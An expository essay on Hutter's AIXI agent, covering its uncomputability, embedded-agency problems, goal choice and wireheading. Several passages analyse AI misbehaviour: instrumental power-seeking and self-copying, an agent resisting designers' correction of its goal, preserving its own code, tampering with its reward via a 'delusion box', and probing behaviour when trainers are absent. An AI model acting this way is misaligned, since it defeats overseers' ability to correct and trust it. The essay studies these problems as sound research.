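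AIXI's equation depends on the total weight of all programs that print a given series of percepts. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print the right percept on the next step, or never, and no general method can tell which. The best anyone can do is run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints the series. If the programs predicting a reward have so far contributed 0.003 and those predicting no reward 0.001, a reward looks three times as likely as no reward. A seven-bit program that has run for years without output may then predict no reward and add 0.008 to that side's total. The totals approach the true weights, but nobody can know how much weight is still missing.

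There might still be a shortcut to AIXI's actions that avoids calculating the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that there is none:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. Another program can then act as an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever after the first departure.
2. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some starting weight w above zero.
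3. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. In this environment they are all zero, so the reward it expects from carrying on eventually falls below w.
4. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and it promises full reward for a departure. Departing is therefore worth at least w.
5. AIXI would depart, which contradicts the assumption that it does what the program computes.

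The one exception is an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. It has only finitely many possible histories, so a finite table can list all its actions, and a program could contain that table. But no single program can work out the right entries for every lifetime.

### How closely a program can approach it

An uncomputable quantity may still be limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer so that the answers settle on the right value, though nobody may know when they have settled. One can stop such a program at any time and use its latest answer. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

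The standard version of AIXI with an infinite future does not meet it, for two reasons. First, when two actions are equally good, AIXI may take either, but establishing that they are exactly equal means comparing infinitely many digits. Second, some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing percepts at some point, as if the world had ended, and Hutter's original definition counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and another gives 0.01 followed by zero reward forever, the original definition prefers the second action.

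Leike and Hutter repaired both problems. They let the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they counted every reward the agent expects to collect, including those before the world ends. The resulting agent is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero as the agent ages. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a limit-computable agent that is also weakly asymptotically optimal, based on BayesExp, the agent with extra exploration. A program can therefore approach an agent that is almost AIXI, or one with a guarantee that AIXI lacks. But the program's output cannot show how close it has come, so a user who has to act today does not know whether today's answer is any good.

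### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable design could do what AIXI does, even if it only had to predict. This follows from a 1963 result by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce learning from experience to a formal method. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method can satisfy both conditions.

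The proof takes any computable predictor of bits and constructs a sequence to defeat it. Each bit of the sequence is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the true bit a probability above one half, so it never does better than a coin toss. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The estimate is then 1/3, so the next bit is 1, after which it returns to 1/2 and the next bit is 0. Laplace's rule is therefore defeated by the simple alternating sequence 010101 and so on. A better predictor would look for alternation, but the same construction would then produce another sequence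 that defeats it.

Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, as Solomonoff's is. So AIXI's critics cannot cite human beings as an existing universal learner. If a program could simulate a human brain, there is a computable sequence that the brain would never learn to predict, however long it lived.

Limit computability does not get around Putnam's argument. As Sterkenburg points out, anyone making a prediction must decide when to stop revising it. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and it fails on some computable sequence. If no program can, then nobody has explained how to use the method. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's theory shows there is no universal method of prediction, rather than coming close to being one.

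### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) explains that the time limit keeps AIXItl from waiting forever for a program, and the length limit leaves it with finitely many programs.

The programs in Hutter's construction are candidate agents, each of which proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the candidates that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs these candidates and takes the action with the highest estimate. As measured by these estimates, it therefore does at least as well as any agent within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. It excludes agents that lack such a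 proof, even if they work well.

Each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps. For l = 100 that is about 10³⁰ × t, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years per action even if t were a single step, and each extra bit would double the time. So although AIXItl proves that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, it is no more practical than AIXI.

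Katayama removed the limit on program length. Katayama's agent considers programs in a restricted language, in which every program is certain to finish each step, instead of ordinary programs with a time limit. A program can then calculate the value of each action to any precision. Adding random digits to the starting weights reduces the probability of exact ties to zero. The repair depends on the restricted language being able to describe the agent's world, and by Putnam's argument there must be computable worlds that the language cannot describe.

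### A standard nobody can meet

Some critics conclude that an agent nobody could build is not an intelligence. If they mean that only real things can be intelligent, Hutter need not disagree, since he offers AIXI as a definition. He also claims that AIXI is a standard for real agents, which is worth testing separately.

An unreachable standard can be useful. Nobody can build Carnot's ideal heat engine, but engineers can use it to work out that no engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half its heat into work. The theory behind AIXI supplies a few limits of this kind, such as the bound of K mistakes for prediction, but nobody can calculate the main one, AIXI's exact score for universal intelligence, to compare with a real agent's.

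Designers should also be able to use a standard to judge which of two real systems is closer to it. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor can't be used this way, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal machine and computational limits. Every approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, so he thinks the advice to approximate the predictor amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

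*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two common defences of the theory conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that predictors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They also point to computable approximations when critics object that the predictor is uncomputable. But each computable approximation gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences, so they can disagree forever. More shared evidence may even drive them further apart. A defender could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be an assumption about the world, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

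These arguments weaken the case for using AIXI as a guide for engineers, but not the claim that its behaviour would be intelligent. A defender can still argue for one particular universal machine, but only on grounds from outside the theory.

### A world without AIXI in it

AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so no world that contains AIXI is among its hypotheses. More computing power would not help, because AIXI already has an unlimited amount. AIXItl has the same problem on a smaller scale. It takes far more than t steps per cycle, so it is not one of the programs it considers.

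AIXI's uncomputability matters when two AIXIs interact. For example, they might play matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Each AIXI is part of the other's environment, so both environments are uncomputable. The proof that AIXI's predictions converge assumes a computable environment, so it does not apply to either player.

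The same gap appears when an agent has to think about itself. In AIXI's equation, each hypothesis is a program that receives the agent's actions as inputs and doesn't have to model how they are produced. Critics call this a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the boundary could lead to a kind of despair. An approximation of AIXI might learn physics, discover that a computer already determines its actions, and conclude that its choices make no difference.

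Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI and has written with Hutter, replies to Christiano that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input, and that a program that reads them is shorter than one that derives them from the physics of a computer. Wyeth adds that hypotheses on which no action matters should not affect AIXI's choice, because they should favour no action over any other. This is a good answer to Christiano, but it confirms that AIXI has no reason to identify itself with the computer.

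The boundary between agent and environment is harmless for some purposes. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents that are patterns inside their environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. An agent there would occupy a finite patch of cells. They prove that if the rest of the grid affects the patch only through the cells that serve as its inputs, it is correct to treat the agent and environment as separate. Assuming this boundary misleads an agent when the world can affect it other than through its inputs.

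### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI on a computer in its chest and considers dropping an anvil on that computer. The robot may have learned that anvils crush things, including cameras and motors. But it chooses actions on the assumption that it will keep choosing them whatever happens to the computer. It may therefore expect the blow to change what it sees but not to end its ability to act.

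*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender, discusses several repairs. The defender suggests, for example, punishing the robot whenever it approaches something dangerous. The critic answers that a robot built to rescue climbers has to work near cliffs, and that a single wrong step comes without warning. The robot would also learn only about dangers its trainers recognise. It might notice that people deliver the punishments, and test what happens when nobody is there.

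The defender then proposes adding hypotheses under which the percepts end. AIXI already has some, since Leike and Hutter allow for programs that stop producing percepts. If rewards are never negative, such an ending is as bad as receiving no reward forever. The critic replies that an agent that has always received percepts will favour programs that continue them, because a program with a special rule for stopping is longer.

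Whether the robot drops the anvil depends on how much weight those hypotheses have and how much reward the others predict it will gain. If dropping the anvil offers no benefit, even a tiny weight on those hypotheses is enough to stop the robot. But if they have a weight of one in a million, and the other hypotheses predict on average that dropping the anvil will raise the robot's future reward by one part in 100,000, the robot will drop it. A person in the same position would reason from other people's deaths, but AIXI has no hypothesis under which it is one agent among others of the same kind.

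Wyeth thinks a small extension of AIXI could learn about its body from minor accidents. If the agent can see which actions its body performs, and these sometimes differ from the ones it chose, it can learn that events in the world interfere with its control. The defender in the dialogue similarly suggests putting a magnet near one of the robot's fuses and letting the robot see its right arm slow down. Both suggestions assume that the agent survives enough minor damage to learn from, and that fatal damage resembles it. Wyeth also observes that people survived for thousands of years while believing that the mind is separate from the body. Evolution seems to have protected them with pain. So an agent can live with a false view of itself, as long as something else has given it the right fears.

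AIXI itself makes no mistake about the anvil, because it is defined as being outside the world, where no anvil can reach it. The problem arises when people use AIXI as the ideal for agents with bodies. Most people would count looking after oneself as part of acting intelligently, but AIXI's definition assumes that the agent is already safe.

### When others can look inside

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described two games in which an agent's inner workings affect its reward. In the first, a robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it inspects the first eight memory registers of Rob's machine and finds a simple program that is certain to drop the cargo on the next turn. A short fixed program can meet this condition, but AIXItl cannot, however often it plays, because it controls only the contents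 of its output register, not the registers that contain its own code.

The other game doesn't require anyone to read code. If Rob and Omega cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can exploit Omega, which gives Rob 3 and Omega 0, but working out how takes a lot of computation and heats up Rob's machine. Omega can measure the heat and refuses to cooperate with a hot machine, so each gets 1. A simple agent that stays cool gets 2. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, so it is always hot and always gets 1.

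Despite these games, Soares calls AIXI a powerful toy model of intelligence. He disputes the claim that AIXItl is better than every other agent with the same limits on time and length. He grants that one could connect AIXItl's output to its own code, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, and the proofs about AIXItl would not cover it.

Wyeth first replies that nobody could read AIXI's code, because it has none. That is true of AIXI, but Soares's games concern AIXItl, which does have code. Wyeth also doubts that such situations matter much in practice, and points out that people would do badly in them too. If a doctor would treat patients only if a brain scan showed a certain pattern, few patients could produce it. The best they could do would be to direct their attention to certain thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI this ability, with an inner program that chooses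 which computations an outer program performs and observes the results. This could win Soares's first game if Omega inspected only the outer program. But the proposal assumes that nobody cares about the inner program, and in the heat game the inner program would matter too unless it needs little computation.

Wyeth originally presented these replies as answers to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later called that a drastic overstatement, and now says that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but insufficiently formal. He accepts that AIXI is not part of its world and that it does not cover agents that improve themselves. He still complains that critics rarely prove exactly where the theory fails. His complaint is fair about the anvil problem, which rests largely on informal guesses about what short programs would predict, but less fair to Soares, who wrote the first game as a working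 program.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to let agents reason about others like themselves. The obstacle had been the trick behind Turing's and Putnam's proofs, in which a program does the opposite of the prediction made about it. They removed this obstacle by allowing the predictor to answer at random in certain cases.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that toss coins and may themselves consult the oracle. A typical question is whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above one half and no if it is below. If it is exactly one half, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

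A program can query the oracle about whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then do the opposite, printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half. Either answer is allowed in that case, so there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle is consistent in this way for all such programs at once.

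One can then define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. This agent chooses actions by comparing expected rewards, which it can do with the oracle's help, so it is itself such a program. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, two of these agents can each correctly predict that the other will show heads half the time.

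In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed that reflective oracles solve a long-standing problem in game theory, that of finding a wide class of policies that includes the best responses of an agent unsure which policies in the class the others follow. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing policy alone. Agents like AIXI have no such guarantee, because they may stop exploring too early. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, though a program can approach one in the limit. The solution also assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers.

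The oracle does not solve the anvil problem, because although it puts agents like AIXI into the environment, the reasoning agent still chooses its actions from outside it.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues take that further step with an agent that forms hypotheses about whole universes, including itself. The agent predicts its own next action just as it predicts its next percept, and learns about itself from what it does. In principle, one of its hypotheses could describe how damage to its machinery would change its behaviour, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot do.

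For an agent's predictions to converge, its hypotheses must include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent and all its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, while still including every computable universe and giving more weight to the simpler ones. Their agents can predict one another consistently, including what each expects the others to expect.

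An agent's predictions about itself can also change what it should do. Suppose an agent plays a game against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed always gains 1 by defecting. But if the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the copy will choose as it does, it expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. It cooperates whenever it puts that chance above 75%.

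Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple universes leads agents to expect some similarity of this kind. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description can apply to both. The agent does not have to see anyone's code to benefit from this.

The argument for cooperating assumes evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, and its action doesn't cause the copy's choice. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Someone who prefers the causal theory can accept that these agents predict well and still think they choose badly.

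These agents are embedded in the sense that they represent themselves as part of the world. They still need an oracle and unlimited computation, so they could not fit inside a world like ours. Lewandowski and colleagues instead consider an agent that occupies a finite part of its environment and so always has less capacity than the world around it. Its goal rewards behaviour that keeps growing more complex but remains predictable from experience. Any agent that stops learning does worse at this goal than it could. AIXI does not have this capacity limit, because it can represent every computable hypothesis from the start.

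## Whether an agent that is given its goals can be intelligent

AIXI chooses its actions but not its goal, which is always to collect reward. Some critics conclude that it is not intelligent. A plausible version of their argument is:

1. An intelligent agent chooses its own goals.
2. AIXI's goal comes from outside, in the form of rewards that it did not choose.
3. So AIXI is not intelligent.

Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite Legg's thesis for a refutation. Legg and Hutter's replies to critics, published a year before the thesis, do not mention choosing goals. But the slides do contain some material for an answer, including an account of free will. Hutter thinks that people have effective free will if nobody can predict their next decision and tell them what it will be. AIXI does well by this standard, since no program can compute its actions. However, the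 standard concerns actions, and an agent can act unpredictably while its goal never changes.

### Goals that AIXI sets for itself

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For someone who saves money to buy a bicycle, saving is an instrumental goal. AIXI has only one final goal, but it forms instrumental goals without being told to.

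In his slides, Hutter suggests a Mars robot whose reward depends on its battery level and on evidence of water or life. Suppose instead that only finding water earns reward. Each step of prospecting earns 1, a full battery lasts for four such steps, and recharging takes one step and earns nothing. With a full battery and nine steps left, a robot that never recharges earns 4, while one that recharges after four steps earns 8. Once AIXI had learned how the battery worked, it would compare these futures and recharge. Keeping the battery charged would then be one of its goals, even though charging earns no reward and no designer specified that goal. With a full battery and only four steps left, AIXI would drop the goal because recharging could no longer increase its reward.

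The slides list survival, information, energy, power and security as possible instrumental goals for almost any agent. Exploration is another. In 2012 Hutter expected a robot controlled by AIXI to improve itself, and to copy itself if it believed the copies would be useful. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they used.

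Most of the goals people choose in everyday life, such as taking a particular course or living in a particular place, are also instrumental. If intelligence requires choosing goals of this kind, AIXI meets the requirement. The objection is therefore a problem for AIXI only if it concerns final goals.

### Choosing a final goal

It is hard to see how any agent could choose all its final goals. Suppose someone has to decide between a life devoted to music and one devoted to mathematics. If they choose by asking which would do more good, then doing good is their final goal, and music and mathematics are means to it. If they chose that goal too, they needed a further standard for choosing it, and so on. The series has to end with either a standard they did not choose or an arbitrary choice. An agent that picked its final goal by rolling dice would have chosen it, but nobody would call the agent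 more intelligent for that.

People's final goals also began with something they did not choose. Legg and Hutter point out that the human body interprets events as good or bad, for example by producing pain when someone touches a hot object. Nobody chose to find burns painful or sugar pleasant. If having an unchosen final goal ruled out intelligence, no human would be intelligent.

This argument shows only that an agent can't choose all its goals from nothing. An agent could still revise some goals in light of others. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing each plank while they stand on the rest. People may revise their goals in a similar way, judging any one of them by the others. Someone who values both loyalty and honesty may decide, after a friend commits fraud, that loyalty matters less than they had thought.

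AIXI cannot revise the goals it is given. Hutter imagined a robot whose reward combined its own well-being with its teachers' approval, so it would have to balance the two. But its designers would have fixed the formula for combining them, and nothing the robot learned could change it. AIXI therefore does differ from people in this respect, even though people did not choose their first goals either.

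It is less clear whether this difference concerns intelligence. The expert definitions that Legg and Hutter collected give little support for thinking it does, since most leave the goal open. Tying intelligence to one goal also leads to strange results. Legg and Hutter remark that if the goal were survival or having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

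An agent that can change its final goal may still have good reason not to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function. A utility function assigns a value to every possible history. For AIXI, the value at each step is the latest reward.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its goal with one that every situation fully satisfies. Suppose ten games remain. The agent will win six if it keeps its goal, but only one if it replaces the goal, because it will then have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would value the two options as follows.

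| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its play to | Keeping the goal | Changing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have at the time | stay the same | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | stay the same | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | get worse after the change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent does not realise that changing its goal would affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will continue to act optimally by its original goal, whatever changes it makes to itself. It may still rewrite its code to run faster.

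An agent that foresees the results of changing its final goal will usually reject the change, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that would make them perfectly happy but indifferent to their children, because they would judge the offer by their present concern for their children. Refusing would not show a lack of intelligence.

The theorem assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect its percepts. That assumption can fail if others can inspect the agent's goals, as Omega inspects Rob's memory in Soares's game, and the agent may then benefit from changing them. A trader, for example, might profit from coming to value honesty if customers could see that the change was real.

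The theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that an agent can keep the same final goal for life and still understand exactly how to change it. It does not show that AIXI would protect its goal, because AIXI is not a realistic agent. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a change to its own policy, and Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a strict division between agent and world are typically ignorant.

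The theorem also implies that if the designers of a realistic agent specify the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since exploring usually lowers the reward it expects.

### Intelligence that questions its goals

The critics' best argument is that intelligence includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing and acting on the answer. Suppose a mistake in the chess program gives the agent a point for every game it loses. A reward-maximising agent might work out exactly what its designers meant and still lose on purpose, while a person in its place would probably ask whether losing was worth doing.

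Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made an argument of this kind in 2021, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon think this is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But people also have a more general intelligence, which lets them reflect on their ends. Müller and Cannon object that some arguments about the danger of superintelligent machines rely on general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in another. By their distinction, AIXI has a great deal of instrumental intelligence but lacks the ability to reflect on its goals, which general intelligence requires.

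AIXI's defenders can reply that it could understand any question about its goals. If its percepts included people arguing about ethics, it would learn to predict what they said next, and it would join in persuasively if that earned reward. Its only failure would be not acting on the conclusions. A person who understands why cruelty is wrong but is cruel anyway seems to have a bad character rather than a weak intellect. Hutter lists as an open question whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths or friendly.

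The reply is convincing if there are no facts about which final goals are worth pursuing. In that case, reflection can do little more than make an agent's goals consistent with one another, and AIXI has only one goal, so it has no inconsistency to remove. But some philosophers believe there are such facts and that anyone who fully grasps them will be moved by them. If they are right, AIXI's indifference to these facts would show that it did not fully grasp them, however well it could predict ethical debates.

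*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reports Bostrom's view that the orthogonality thesis may hold even if beliefs alone can move someone to act, which the Humean theory of motivation denies. The paper also sets aside the question of whether there are moral facts, because philosophers disagree about what the question means and no experiment can currently settle it. AIXI can't settle that question either. Its equation works with any assignment of rewards, so the orthogonality thesis is true of AIXI by construction. This supports the thesis for instrumental intelligence, where Müller and Cannon already accept it.

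In *Open-ended intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum, who publishes as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas reject the whole framework of agents and goals, in which intelligence is an agent's competence at a problem or goal that somebody has specified in advance. For them, intelligence is the process of self-organisation in which agents, with their boundaries and values, take shape. Their model is a child's cognitive development. The goal of becoming a violinist, for example, forms along with the person who has it, rather than being present at birth and guiding a search for the best way to achieve it.

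Weaver and Veitas fairly describe something that AIXI's definition leaves out. AIXI has a complete set of actions, a reward channel and a goal from its first cycle, so the process that interests them is already over. But their concept of intelligence does not replace Legg and Hutter's. Once a child has grown up and wants to play the violin, we can still ask how good they are at finding ways to learn it, and how good they would be at other tasks. Psychologists who test intelligence are usually interested in the second question. Weaver and Veitas show that AIXI is not a theory of how minds develop, but they do not show that a finished agent with a fixed goal is unintelligent.

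### AIXI with other goals

The objection also assumes that AIXI's goal comes from outside. This is true of AIXI as Hutter defined it, but it is easy to build the goal into the agent instead. The Mars robot, for example, could calculate its reward from its own instruments instead of receiving it from Earth. One can also remove reward altogether and keep AIXI's way of learning and planning.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define the goal of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent as ruling out as much as possible of the weight it gives to hypotheses about the world. Suppose the agent has four hypotheses, each with a weight of 1/4. All four predict the same percept after action X, so X rules out nothing. After action Y, two predict one percept and two predict another, so Y rules out half the weight. After action Z, each predicts a different percept, so the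 agent chooses Z because it rules out three quarters of the weight.

The goal of this agent does not depend on anyone's approval, and Hutter mentions it in his slides when he asks whether there is a universal goal. But an agent that wants only to be surprised might watch random static on a television forever, because the static would keep ruling out hypotheses. In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined a version for random environments that ignores such noise.

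Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI much further by replacing total reward with a utility function over entire histories of actions and percepts, which need not include reward at all. The function must be continuous, meaning that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to a history's value. In their example of why this matters, an agent can take a prize once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t. The prize is worth 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous, non-negative utility function.

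The designer also has to decide what a history is worth if it stops early, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the percepts have an even chance of ending before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts half, the second step's a quarter, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total.

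If the end of the percepts means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. But the end might mean that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, while the agent lives on. A cautious agent could then assume that it will get the lowest possible reward, 1 per step, from that point on. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which reverses the agent's choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting such endings as death. The cautious interpretation also has the technical advantage that if a program can approach the utility function from below, a program can also approach the value of the best policy from below.

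These results show that collecting reward is not essential to AIXI's kind of intelligence. But AIXI still doesn't choose its final goal, because somebody has to write the utility function. The objection therefore applies in a narrower form, to every agent with a fixed utility function.

No behaviour could confirm or refute this form of the objection. Everitt and colleagues note that every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy recommends. If a woman trains as a lawyer, loses interest in the law and becomes a nun, some fixed utility function makes everything she did optimal. Legg and Hutter's definition depends only on behaviour, so it can't require an agent to change its final goal, because no behaviour would prove that the agent had done so. A critic can answer that such a function is just a list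 of what the woman would do, and that whoever wrote the list had already made her choices for her. This is Block's complaint about the look-up table, applied to goals.

### Agents that control their own reward

Legg and Hutter noticed a different problem with reward. They wrote that if an agent completely controlled its rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time, and their framework would become meaningless. They suggested that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. In their framework the environment issues the rewards, but a capable agent can change its environment, including the source of the rewards.

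Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to alter its percepts in any way. A reward-seeking agent like AIXI would program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and let r be the average reward that it could earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

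$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that it has one. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box as well. An agent whose goal is a particular observation would fake it if that was quicker. An agent that tries to predict its percepts correctly would make them trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because it can learn little from percepts it has programmed. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs.

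Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not take drugs, because they would lead to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. This is a good reason to avoid a harmful drug, but the delusion box does no harm. An agent that can set its reward to the maximum only needs to make sure it can keep doing so. Ring and Orseau describe a simplified case in which the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The risk of death would therefore make the agent look for a safe place to use the box rather than give it up.

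This behaviour is not what the designers wanted, but it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A salesman who forges sales figures to earn his bonus is dishonest, but he may be very clever. Ring and Orseau's four agents use the same equation to learn and plan, and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. If AIXI used the box because of a fault in its learning or planning, the knowledge-seeking agent would have the same fault. Ring and Orseau also mention a simpler robot, whose designers wanted it to explore but rewarded it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon found that driving in circles earned the most reward.

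The problem does limit what a high score for universal intelligence means. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment with a delusion box counts as easy, so the score cannot distinguish an agent that solves problems from one that has learned to tamper with its reward.

Designers could try to avoid the problem by specifying the goal differently. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish the true reward from the reward that the agent observes. An agent that makes its sensor always report 1 has changed only the observed reward. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its percepts. An agent whose goal is to water plants then gains no utility from a fake picture of healthy plants if its model represents the picture as fake.

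Hibbard's proposal depends on the model being accurate. He admits this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

An agent that keeps its goal can still tamper with its rewards. The realistic chess agent would refuse to replace its goal, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to receive high rewards without winning. A utility function over histories, like Wyeth and Hutter's, can depend on the agent's actions, so it can penalise tampering. But the designer then has to specify in advance which actions count as tampering, which may be hard if the agent is cleverer than the designer.

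### Why total reward has a limit

Critics also call Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward unrealistic. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe does not contain rewards, because a reward is an interpretation of what happens. A more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. The limit would then belong to the goal system, which somebody designs. Legg and Hutter made the goal system part of the environment only to keep the framework simple.

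This is a good reply, because a limit on reward does not imply a limit on how much good or harm can happen. A teacher can mark essays out of 100 without assuming that there is a best possible essay. Discounting future rewards also keeps the total finite, as long as each reward has a limit.

The limit is also mathematically necessary for an agent like AIXI. In 2009 Peter de Blanc proved, under some further assumptions, that if an agent considers all computable hypotheses and its utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Simple programs can describe enormous numbers, so possible rewards can grow much faster than the universal prior's weights shrink.

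For example, the nth hypothesis in a series might predict a reward of 2ⁿ tomorrow. Stating the number n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so the nth hypothesis has a weight of roughly 1/n², apart from a constant factor. It then adds about 2ⁿ/n² to the expected reward, which is about 10 for n = 10, about 2,600 for n = 20, and more than 10²⁶ for n = 100. The sum has no limit. Experience doesn't help, because all these hypotheses can make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far. If every action has such a series of hypotheses, the agent has no way to compare one action with another. If punishments are unlimited too, the sum may not even have a definite sign.

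A person would have the same problem if they gave some weight to every computable hypothesis and their utility had no limit, so AIXI's need for a limit is not evidence that it is less intelligent than people. Wyeth and Hutter's more general agents also have a limit, because a continuous utility function must be bounded when the numbers of possible actions and percepts are finite.

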